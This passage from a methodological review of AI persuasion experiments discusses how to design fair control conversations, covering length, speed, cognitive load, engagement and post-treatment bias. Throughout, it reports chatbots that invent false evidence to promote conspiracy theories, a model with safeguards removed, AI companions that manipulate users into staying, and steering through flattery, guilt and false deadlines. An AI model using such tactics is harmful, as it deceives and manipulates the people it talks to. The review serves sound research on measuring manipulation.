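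The averages also don't show that large changes in belief were more common in the debunking group. Belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people in that group, but for only 7% in the promoting group. The limits of the scale explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The published effect sizes imply that the starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed around 55, about 90% of people had room for a 40-point fall and only about two thirds had room for a 40-point rise.

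The design also needs a model that follows both instructions. Costello and colleagues used an automated judge and found that GPT-4o tried to persuade in the assigned direction in at least 97% of conversations in the first two experiments. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. With that model, one group would have received an argument and the other a refusal, so the conversations would have had little in common except the topic.

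After the promoting conversations, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for the ethics of the study, but it is a before-and-after change with no control, because only the promoting group gave this extra rating. People who have just learned that an AI deceived them can also easily guess which answer the researcher expects.

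### Removing the false claims

The third experiment kept the goals but told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The second experiment used the same version without this restriction, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of a single tactic, inventing evidence.

| Model and instructions | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
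|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The restriction reduced the promoting effect by about 7 points and hardly changed the debunking effect. The model didn't seem to say much less under the restriction, since it averaged 12.0 checkable claims about the theory per conversation, compared with 12.6 without it. These averages combine both directions, though, so the fall in the promoting conversations could be larger.

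This is some of the best evidence that a particular manipulative tactic matters, but it has two weaknesses. The second and third experiments recruited their participants separately, so assignment to the restricted model was not random. The instruction to be accurate may also have changed the model's tone. A model that has to defend a false theory with true statements will probably sound less certain and concede more, and readers may respond to those changes as well as to the missing evidence. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to the two versions of the model within one experiment, and either have judges rate how confident each conversation sounds or tell both versions to write with the same confidence.

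The promoting model still raised belief by 4.6 points when only about one in seventeen of its claims was clearly false. A careful selection of true facts can apparently make a false theory more believable. If a researcher counts misleading selection as manipulation, the facts in the control conversation would need to be balanced as well as true.

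## Experiments that change length, speed or format

An experiment can also keep a chatbot's persuasive goal the same and change only the conversation's length, speed or format. The difference in outcomes then indicates how large a spurious effect an unmatched control could produce.

The largest experiment of this kind is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that was later revised. The paper compares AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In the first three experiments, participants rated their opinion of a British policy on a 0–100 scale before and after a text chat, and the control group had an off-topic conversation with an AI.

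The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points in the first experiment, but its replies were also much longer and faster. They averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The debaters were slow partly because the chat software blocked copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer.

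### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers added a constrained AI, whose messages were about as short and slow as the debaters' had been. They tested it alongside the unconstrained AI and 43 of the debaters, who had returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. In these sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

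To match speed, the software delayed each message by a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder to match because models follow word targets only loosely. The researchers therefore gave the model a new target every day, so that its average length over the whole experiment would match the debaters'.

Let E be the debaters' average message length, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the planned sample already collected. If the model's remaining messages average ℓ words, its final average will be pM + (1 − p)ℓ. Setting this equal to E and solving for ℓ gives the next day's target:

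ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model exceeds that target too, the next day's target will be even lower.

This method matches the average message length but not the spread, since a model that starts out too wordy sends longer messages to early participants than to later ones. The corrections can also become extreme toward the end. If the overall target is 51 words and a model has averaged 55 with 90% of the sample collected, its next target is (51 − 0.9 × 55) / 0.1 = 15 words, which leaves little room for an argument. Adjusting the prompt in a pilot would keep the later corrections small.

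The unconstrained AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 pp (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7). The difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). This interval makes a lead of 2 pp for either side unlikely, which suggests that the two performed about equally.

The comparison between the two AIs is more useful for designing control conversations. Both had the same goal and the same kind of instructions, and participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 percentage points more persuasive (2.8 to 5.5), so the limits on length and speed, or something that changed with them, caused the difference. A study that compared a fast, wordy manipulative chatbot with a slow, terse honest one arguing for the same policy could therefore find a gap of about 4 points even if the manipulation had no effect.

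However, the AI kept most of its effect under the limits. The constrained AI moved opinions about 9.7 percentage points more than the off-topic conversation did, compared with about 13.8 points for the unconstrained AI.

### What changed along with length

The following table compares the three kinds of persuader in the second experiment. The total word count is the average number of turns multiplied by the average message length, so it is approximate. The debaters' message length and number of claims are also approximate, because they come from the reported increases after coaching.

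| | Coached debaters | Constrained AI | Unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | about 60 | about 51 | 294 |
| Turns | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Total words | about 280 | about 330 | about 1,900 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 4.6 | about 12 | about 37 |
| Effect compared with off-topic chat | 9.7 pp | about 9.7 pp | about 13.8 pp |

The two AIs had almost the same number of turns, so turn count can't explain the gap between them. But message length, reply speed and the number of factual claims all changed together, and any of them could have contributed.

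The delay alone could matter a lot. At 92 seconds per message, a participant with the constrained AI spent about ten minutes waiting. Some may have got bored or opened another browser tab, while others may have used the time to think of objections. To separate speed from length, researchers could test short and long messages, each with and without the delay. If short, fast messages persuaded people as well as long, fast ones, the delay would explain the loss in persuasion. If they did no better than short, slow ones, the shorter length would explain it.

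The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it could fit into a conversation. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI conditions of the first two experiments. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was no longer significant. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment.

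This evidence is consistent with the researchers' explanation but can't establish it. They didn't vary the number of claims separately from the number of words, and a chatbot that writes almost six times as much per message will produce more of nearly everything, including examples, reassurance and repetition. Each of these could correlate with persuasion across conditions about as well as the number of claims does.

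The researchers call their measure "fact density", but it is a count of claims per conversation. Per 100 words, the constrained AI made more claims than the unconstrained AI, about 3.6 compared with 1.9. Apparently the model responded to the limit by cutting other material more than facts. A researcher who shortens a manipulative chatbot's messages to match a control should therefore expect the mix of content to change along with the amount.

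### Do claims explain the effect?

The coached debaters fit the claims explanation rather poorly. The unconstrained AI made 37 claims to their 4.6, a difference of about three doublings, and beat them by 4.1 pp, or about 1.4 pp per doubling. The constrained AI made 12 claims, about 1.4 doublings more than the debaters, so at that rate it should have beaten them by about 1.9 pp. It tied with them instead, and 1.9 pp is just outside the 95% interval.

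Total word count fits the tie better, since the debaters and the constrained AI wrote similar amounts. But this calculation uses only three conditions and some approximate figures. Elite debaters may also choose better claims than an AI, or argue each one more persuasively.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by many of the same researchers, compared eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values and providing information. Persuasion was 0.30 pp higher for each additional claim that a strategy produced on average. The information strategy produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

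The same study also tested a reward model, a second model that scores at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from some other improvement in the replies, perhaps stronger or clearer arguments. The number of claims probably matters, but conversations with the same number can still differ considerably in persuasiveness.

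Longer, more informative conversations can also be less accurate. With the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other strategies, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Across the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI averaged 22.5 claims per conversation. Of these, 30%, or almost seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

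A researcher who asks an honest control chatbot for more facts, to match a talkative manipulative one, may therefore also get more falsehoods, and participants probably won't notice them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Researchers should check the facts in both conversations rather than rely on participants' impressions of honesty.

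It is less clear whether false claims are more persuasive than the same number of true ones. In the 2025 study, telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. The instruction to be accurate made much more difference in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, perhaps because most policy positions have more true facts in their favour than conspiracy theories do.

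### Five to ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* invited all its participants to a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The results below on policy opinions cover only the people who answered.

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
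| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points but was still significant. In the 2025 study, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the fading probably happens within the first month.

The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattentive answering, or as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies much less to the 11 points that didn't. The same decay would appear if some people were persuaded and then forgot the arguments, or if they moved the slider to be agreeable and went back to their real opinion once the study was over. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to ask about the policy a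 day or two later, in a survey that appears unrelated to the conversation.

The follow-up also bears on whether the AI overwhelmed people. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave readers less chance to think of counterarguments, in which case length would work more like a manipulative tactic than like information. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is weak evidence that the AI did not overwhelm anyone, because the interval for the human persuaders runs from no lasting effect to about a quarter of the original one, and the researchers didn't plan the follow-up in advance.

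### A conversation compared with a single message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* includes a larger change of format. It directly compares participants who had a conversation with an AI to participants who read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model.

| Model | Effect of the message | Additional effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 2.94 pp |
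| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 3.60 pp |

A message that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. (The paper describes GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

The difference is clearly real, but it reflects more than interaction. The study's persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so participants spent far longer on the topic than people who read the message. They also had to state their own views, could raise objections and get answers, and probably read much more than 200 words.

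Extra claims probably explain only part of the gain. At 0.30 pp per claim, a conversation with GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims than the message to gain 2.94 pp. Conversations in the study averaged 5.6 claims, although that average includes weaker models, which may have made fewer.

Giving the models personal information about participants, such as their initial opinions and their reasons for them, added only 0.43 percentage points on average, so knowing more about the participant doesn't seem to explain much either. But this doesn't measure the benefit of answering objections as they come up, which a model can do without background information.

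Researchers could isolate the effect of taking part by showing each person in the static group the full transcript of someone else's conversation. Both groups would read the same arguments in the same order, but only the conversation group would take part. A second static group could read the 200-word message, and researchers could compare the two static groups to measure the effect of the extra text. The transcript readers would see answers to another person's objections rather than their own, so any remaining advantage of conversation would include the benefit of tailored answers.

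*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* has a similar limitation. It tested written paragraphs and live discussions with human and bot partners. Its researchers let people discuss naturally, so the depth of the arguments varied between conditions, as did the number of arguments in the live discussions. They suggest coding each message for its argument structure, rhetorical strategy and strength of evidence. This would reveal differences in argument quality that counting words or claims misses.

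*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive models are relative to humans. It found no significant difference between eight comparisons that used a single message and four that used an interactive exchange (p = 0.525). This result is compatible with the 2025 experiment, because conversation could make both models and humans more persuasive without changing their relative performance. With only twelve comparisons from different studies, the meta-analysis could also easily have missed a modest difference. The direct experiment is much better evidence that a conversation persuades people more than a short message does.

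### Nuisance or mechanism

Longer replies could change beliefs whatever they contain, for instance by tiring people or making the chatbot look knowledgeable, or they could change beliefs because they contain more persuasive material. The evidence favours the second explanation. When the AI had to write less, people felt that they had learned less and that its arguments were weaker. In the 2025 study, persuasion increased when the AI was asked for more information.

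There is also some evidence that length has little effect when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had no persuasive goal, and their first replies differed greatly in length. The number of words people received didn't predict how much their values shifted, and adjusting for it didn't change the comparison between the chatbots. The smallest slope the study could reliably detect was about 0.1 on its scale per 100 words, so a weaker relationship could still exist.

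Length was probably part of the mechanism in these experiments, though claims, other arguments and reply speed may also have contributed. A study of manipulation should still match conversations on length if an honest chatbot could gain the same 4.2 percentage points by writing more.

How much a difference in length matters depends on the kind of control. If the control chatbot argues honestly for the same conclusion, extra words give it more chances to persuade, so keeping its messages short could considerably exaggerate the effect of manipulation. If the control is neutral, longer messages may have little effect on its users, unless the added facts favour one side. But the manipulative chatbot's effect could still be 4 percentage points larger with long messages than with short ones.

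These findings are about opinions, and information may matter less for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.85 in the second of two studies), but they didn't change behaviour more (r = −0.16). Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

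Other kinds of information may still affect behaviour. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with an off-topic conversation, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 6.4 pence. The experiment didn't include an AI with constrained message length and speed, so it can't show how much of the 10.8-pence gap came from longer and faster messages.

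## Cognitive load and engagement

Two 90-word messages can take very different amounts of effort to read. An assistant recommending headphones could write 90 words comparing impedance, driver size and Bluetooth codecs, or 90 words describing a noisy train ride on which someone still heard every word of a podcast. The first message has a higher cognitive load, and the second is probably more engaging. Matching the two conversations on length and reply speed would not remove either difference.

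Cognitive load and engagement can vary separately, since a good detective story is both demanding and absorbing. But both affect how much people think about an argument, and psychologists have run experiments that disrupt this thinking since the 1960s.

### Distraction experiments

Festinger and Maccoby (1964), in *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications*, played male students a speech attacking college fraternities. Some students watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech over an unrelated, amusing film. Fraternity members who watched the amusing film were afterward more hostile to fraternities than members who watched the speaker. Among students who didn't belong to a fraternity, which film they watched made no clear difference.

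Festinger and Maccoby proposed that people silently argue against a speech that attacks something they value, and that the film kept the fraternity members too busy to do so. But the film may also have put them in a better mood. Although the two versions had the same words and length, they differed in engagement as well as load.

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) used a duller distraction in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to a message about tuition fees at their university while noting where an X appeared on a screen, and the researchers increased the distraction by making the Xs appear more often. If distraction blocks thinking in general, it should block approving thoughts as well as objections. Consistent with this, distraction increased agreement when the arguments were weak and reduced it when they were strong. When distracted, students also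 listed fewer objections to the weak arguments and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong ones afterwards.

A later meta-analysis by Buller (1986) separated distractions unrelated to the message, such as the Xs, from those that arise from the communication itself. Irrelevant distractions generally reduced attitude change, moderately at best, because people understood less of the message. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction works by blocking counterarguments, but the studies may not have tested this fairly because of problems with how they measured counterarguing.

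An average fall in persuasion is compatible with the results of Petty, Wells and Brock if most of the messages in the meta-analysis had reasonably good arguments. Still, their finding that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive is less well supported than textbook accounts might suggest. The best guess is that extra load would make a chatbot somewhat less persuasive.

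Distractions in the communication itself, including violations of conversational expectations, changed people's attitudes by changing how they felt about the source. If a control chatbot violates these expectations, for instance by giving long answers to simple questions to match the length of another conversation, people may like it less and pay less attention to it.

The effect of distraction probably also depends on the belief. In the 1976 thesis *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, distraction did not make people more receptive to attacks on cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them questioned. Someone who has never had to defend a belief has few counterarguments for distraction to block. The result fits the counterargument explanation, but a failure to find an effect is weak support for it, and the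 thesis recommends repeating the procedure with a belief that isn't a truism.

### How unequal load biases a comparison

If load helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones, a mismatch in load between conversations can bias a chatbot study in either direction. In an invented example, two assistants recommend the same headphones with the same arguments. One also uses manipulative tactics, which add 2 percentage points at any level of load, but its conversation happens to be more demanding.

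| Arguments that both assistants use | Shift without tactics, easy conversation | Shift without tactics, demanding conversation | Shift with tactics, demanding conversation | Apparent effect of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 − 2 = +5 pp |
| Strong | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 − 8 = −1 pp |

With weak arguments, the tactics look more than twice as effective as they are. With strong arguments, they seem to backfire.

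A team can estimate whether its arguments are strong or weak by showing them to a separate group and asking people to list the thoughts that come to mind. If most of these thoughts are objections, that suggests the arguments are weak. However, a chatbot writes new arguments for each participant, and most conversations will contain both strong and weak ones, so equalising cognitive load across conditions is safer than trying to predict the bias.

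### Measuring load and engagement

Researchers can measure load and engagement in a text conversation in several ways, and the manipulation could change every one of them.

| Measure | What the researcher records | How manipulation could change it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Ratings of how demanding the conversation was | A false deadline adds time pressure, and a guilt trip adds frustration |
| Secondary task | How quickly people press a key when a signal appears | An alarming message holds attention and slows the response, even if it is easy to read |
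| Reading and reply times | Seconds from the chatbot's message to the first keystroke, and from there to the reply | Urgency speeds people up, and doubt slows them down |
| Recall test | Answers to questions about what the chatbot wrote | Emotional or surprising claims may be easier to remember |
| Engagement ratings | Ratings of interest, attention and enjoyment | People may rate a chatbot highly because it flattered or persuaded them |
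| Words written | Length of the participant's messages | Personal questions draw longer answers |
| Time on page | Minutes in the conversation | Guilt about leaving can keep people there |

The NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA developed for people such as pilots, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Researchers often report only the average, which can mislead in a study of manipulation. If a false deadline raises time pressure by 30 points out of 100 and frustration by 18, the average rises by (30 + 18) / 6 = 8 points, although the text is no harder to read. Reporting the scales separately would show that the increase came from the tactic. Mental demand and effort are the most useful scales for matching.

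A secondary task gives a more objective measure, but it also adds load. Pressing a key whenever a dot appears is much like noting the position of an X, so the task could change how persuasive the chatbot is. Researchers can avoid this by giving the task to a separate sample of people who talk to the same two chatbots. Typing interferes with pressing the key, so the dots should appear only while people are reading.

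The software can record reading times without interrupting participants. Dividing each time by the number of words adjusts for small differences in length, so 27 seconds on a 90-word message becomes 0.3 seconds per word. A slow reader may be struggling, fascinated or looking at another browser tab. Participants in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues could not leave the browser window. This rule was meant to stop them from looking up the invented charities, but it also makes reading times easier to interpret.

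A recall test should cover facts that appeared in both conversations, such as the battery life of the cheapest pair. Otherwise, the group whose chatbot mentioned more facts has more to remember. The test should come after the final rating, since it reminds people of the arguments.

Words written and time on page show what people did but not whether they liked it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that manipulative replies to users who were saying goodbye kept them chatting longer, and attributed this to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A control conversation could match a manipulative one in minutes and messages and still be much more pleasant. Ratings are therefore worth collecting too, provided the questions ask about the participant rather than the chatbot. For example, agreement with "My mind wandered" measures attention more directly than a general rating of the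 chatbot.

Measures of cognitive load and engagement are most useful in a pilot, when the team can still revise the prompts. In the final analysis they are post-treatment variables, so adjusting for them can introduce a new bias. Before removing a difference between the manipulative and control conversations, the researcher also has to decide whether it is part of the manipulation being tested. If the manipulative chatbot uses more jargon, the researcher can request plain language in both prompts, but any frustration caused by its guilt trips is part of the effect being tested.

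### Engagement and influence in the DeepMind studies

Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot on several five-point scales. People who discussed health rated it less engaging and more repetitive than people who discussed finance or policy did, even though they had chosen their health topic from a list of three, which the researchers allowed in order to keep them engaged. The model also had the least influence on health topics, relative to the information cards.

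Boredom may not explain why the chatbot persuaded fewer people. The following table gives the ratings beside the share of people whose belief flipped, calculated from the published counts. Each pair of figures lists non-explicit steering first, then explicit steering, which included instructions to use manipulative cues.

| | Health | Finance | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging (1–5) | 3.20 / 3.42 | 3.99 / 4.06 | 4.22 / 4.24 |
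| Repetitive (1–5) | 4.25 / 3.98 | 3.90 / 3.85 | 3.22 / 3.27 |
| Flipped after talking to the model | 41% / 55% | 62% / 65% | 46% / 49% |
| Flipped after reading the cards | 46% | 35% | 31% |

The ratings don't line up neatly with the flips. People found the model most engaging on policy, but it flipped the most beliefs on finance. Health had the smallest share of flips under non-explicit steering, as the boredom explanation would predict. Under explicit steering, though, the model flipped more beliefs on health than on policy, despite an engagement rating 0.8 points lower. Health comes last under both kinds of steering only when the comparison is with the cards, which were unusually persuasive there. (The shares are only roughly comparable, partly because a move to exactly 50 counted as a flip in health but not in policy.)

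The question's wording is also a problem, because people rated the statement that the chatbot "engaged with what I was saying", which is about how well it responded to them rather than how engaged they were. Someone could agree with that statement and still be bored, or disagree with it after a lively argument with a chatbot that ignored their points.

The order of the questions also leaves the direction of causation unclear. People rated the chatbot after giving their final opinion and deciding about their bonus payment, so those it had just persuaded may have rated it more generously. A third factor could have affected both engagement and influence. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick more closely to the information in its instructions, which could have made it repetitive and unconvincing.

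For a study of manipulative content, the comparison within each domain matters more. The two versions of the model were almost equally engaging on policy, but on health, explicit steering came with higher engagement, less repetition and a higher knowledge rating (3.32 compared with 2.78). The gap in perceived knowledge is about 0.4 standard deviations, several times the usual threshold for a negligible difference.

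Health was also the only domain in which explicit steering flipped significantly more beliefs. The manipulative cues may have caused this, or people may have responded to a model that seemed livelier and better informed. Participants could also have rated the model more highly because it had persuaded them. To reduce this problem, independent judges could rate the model's liveliness and knowledge from the transcripts without being told what each participant decided, although the participants' replies might still hint at it.

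How much people enjoy a conversation also depends on what they wanted from it. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer a human or an AI listener, then randomly assigned them to one. People rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had preferred the AI. If a chatbot study lets one group pick the topic or the partner, it should let the other group pick too. Otherwise, the manipulative conversation may seem more engaging simply because people got what they asked for.

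### A warm control without an aim

Matching the control conversation on engagement is hardest when the manipulation is itself engaging. Flattery is pleasant, and a touching story about a gift of headphones holds attention better than a table of specifications. A control chatbot that sticks to the facts will nearly always be duller. If more people buy overpriced headphones from the flattering chatbot, the manipulation may have worked, or people may have paid more attention to an assistant they liked. Cognitive load can make this problem worse, because distracted people tend to rely more on their feelings when they judge a message.

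One solution is a control chatbot that is just as warm and lively but doesn't try to sell any particular product. Both prompts would describe the same personality. The assistant asks what music the shopper likes, makes the occasional joke, tells one short story and pays a compliment in every second message. The steering assistant uses this small talk to promote the overpriced pair, for example by telling a jazz fan that someone with such a good ear deserves better than the cheap model. The warm control compliments the same person's record collection and then describes all the headphones evenly.

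In a pilot, participants would rate how much they enjoyed the conversation and how often their minds wandered. The researcher would revise the duller prompt until the ratings passed an equivalence test with a preset margin. Judges would also read the control transcripts to check that the assistant hadn't recommended a favourite. A friendly model may well do this without instructions, since it is a natural way to be helpful.

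Adding a third group with a plain, neutral assistant would isolate the effect of warmth. Suppose 30% of people buy the overpriced pair from the plain assistant, 36% from the warm one and 48% from the steering one. Warmth alone then adds 6 percentage points, and using it to steer people toward a product adds another 12. Anyone who counts warmth as a sales tactic can use the full 18-point difference between the plain and steering assistants.

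The extra precision takes more participants. For an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual threshold, the study would need roughly these numbers:

| Comparison | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and plain | 18 pp | 110 |
| Steering and warm | 12 pp | 260 |
| Warm and plain | 6 pp | 960 |

A team that mainly wants to measure the effect of steering could assign fewer participants to the plain assistant and accept a rough estimate of the effect of warmth.

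A warm control can also change people in ways that a plain one doesn't. The AI in the experiments by Shi and colleagues was told to be supportive and empathetic, and was given no instruction to persuade. Talking to it still made people more willing to choose an AI for their next emotional conversation, including people who had originally wanted a human. A warm control will therefore hide part of the treatment's effect if the outcome is trust in chatbots or willingness to use one again. It should distort a choice between headphones less, but a shopper who trusts the assistant may still follow any slight preference in its answers.

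Warmth can also complicate studies of beliefs, because a chatbot told to be nice may agree with whatever the participant already thinks. This could push supporters of a policy up the scale and opponents down it. The average would hardly move, but the absolute shifts would grow, and a study that measures only the size of each change would record them as influence. The control prompt should therefore tell the model to be friendly without taking sides. The model's compliments should also respond to things the participant said, because insincere praise would count as manipulation under some definitions.

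The same approach is harder to use with fear and guilt. A control chatbot for a fear appeal would have to frighten people about something unrelated to the outcome, such as burglary in a conversation about headphones. That would be odd enough to distract participants, and an ethics committee could reasonably ask why the study needs to frighten people in a control condition. A more practical comparison would use the same real risk in both conversations, with one chatbot describing it accurately and the other exaggerating it. The accurate version would probably still be less gripping, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the exaggeration and the extra attention it attracts.

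## Comparing conversations after they have taken place

Participants often decide for themselves how long to talk, so conversations with a manipulative chatbot and with its control can differ in their number of turns. Comparing only conversations of the same length can produce an apparent effect where none exists, because the chatbot may have influenced how long each participant talked.

In a hypothetical study, half the participants are open-minded and shift 10 points after any conversation about the issue, however short. The other half are resistant and never shift. Everyone talks to the neutral chatbot for 8 turns, but the manipulative chatbot annoys the resistant half, who leave after 3 turns.

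| | Neutral chatbot | Manipulative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded half | 8 turns, shift of 10 | 8 turns, shift of 10 |
| Resistant half | 8 turns, shift of 0 | 3 turns, shift of 0 |
| Average shift, everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Average shift, 8-turn conversations only | 5 | 10 |

The manipulation has no effect on anyone's belief, but comparing the 8-turn conversations makes it appear to shift belief by 5 points, because the comparison is between open-minded people and a mixture of open-minded and resistant people. A regression that adjusts for the number of turns gives the same false 5 points. Dividing each group's average shift by its average number of turns also produces a false difference, with 0.91 points per turn for the manipulative chatbot and 0.63 for the neutral one.

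The error can also hide an effect or make it appear reversed. If the open-minded half left early instead, because the chatbot had already convinced them, the 8-turn comparison would be 0 against 5, and manipulation would seem to backfire.

The number of turns is a post-treatment variable, meaning researchers measure it after assignment and the assigned condition may have changed it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how comparisons based on such variables can mislead, using an imaginary trial of a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. The course makes many students more interested in politics. If researchers then compare only students with low interest, those who took the course are the ones whose interest it failed to raise, and they tend to be poorer. Those who didn't take it include many students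 whose interest it would have raised, so the course can appear to lower turnout.

In the simplest case, where everyone in the comparison has the same value of the post-treatment variable, their result becomes

apparent effect = true effect + γ × (U₁ − U₀).

U₁ and U₀ are the averages of some unmeasured trait among the treated and control participants in the comparison, and γ is how strongly that trait affects the outcome. In the chatbot example, the trait is open-mindedness, scored 1 or 0, and γ is 10 points. Everyone left in the manipulative group is open-minded, compared with half of the neutral group, so the apparent effect is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 points. Random assignment had made the two averages equal, but selecting conversations by length made them unequal. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

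Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they checked from three leading political science journals, published between 2012 and 2014. The 35 articles adjusted for or selected on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In nine of them, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected it.

### Fixing the number of turns

Researchers can avoid selecting on turn count by fixing the number of turns. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to one of four language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation in four weekly sessions of ten turns each. The software added hidden instructions to participants' messages, telling the model to reply in about 100 words and never to let the user change the subject. The chat page also showed cards suggesting ways to challenge the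 model, so that participants would have something to say for all ten turns.

Because these rules applied to all four models, the conversations were matched on turn count by design and roughly on message length and topic. But 767 of the 5,214 sessions in the raw data (15%) had fewer than ten turns, some because of lost connections. Carrillo and colleagues discarded these sessions, then kept only people who had completed all four sessions and passed checks on their questionnaire answers. The second step removed another 1,367 complete conversations and left 770 of the 2,644 people who had registered.

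That is a reasonable way to build a dataset about repeated conversations. However, fixing the number of turns can replace unequal conversation lengths with unequal dropout, so anyone using the dataset to compare the four models should first find out how many people dropped out with each one. If one model bored sceptics until they quit, it would look more persuasive among the people who remained.

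It also changes the remaining turns, because someone who wanted to leave after turn 3 may type "ok" seven more times and stop reading. A pilot can show how many turns nearly everyone is willing to complete. In the example above that number is 3, and a study with three-turn conversations would correctly find no effect. But a short conversation can't test tactics that depend on building trust.

Another option is to ask for a rating after each of the chatbot's messages, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* does. Researchers could then compare everyone's rating after turn 3, before anybody has left, and keep the longer conversations for other analyses. Asking repeatedly might affect the ratings, for instance by making people want to look consistent.

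### Keeping everyone in the analysis

If participants can leave when they like, the safest analysis compares everyone assigned to one chatbot with everyone assigned to the other, however long they stayed. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. In the example it compares 5 with 5 and correctly finds no effect. It measures the total effect, which includes any effect of driving people away, but it doesn't measure the content effect.

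The analysis needs a final rating from people who leave the conversation early, so the software should take them straight to the last questions and the researcher should pay them in full for answering. Some will close the browser anyway. If the whole resistant half did so, the researcher would be comparing only the open-minded people's shift of 10 with the neutral group's 5, and the false effect would reappear.

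She can then calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data. Suppose everyone started at 50 on a 0–100 scale. The missing people could have shifted by anything from −50 to +50, so the average shift in the manipulative group lies between −20 and 30. Subtracting the neutral group's 5 gives an effect between −25 and 25, a range too wide to be useful. If only 2% of the group were missing, the range would be 2 points wide, so getting people to answer the last question usually helps more than any statistical correction.

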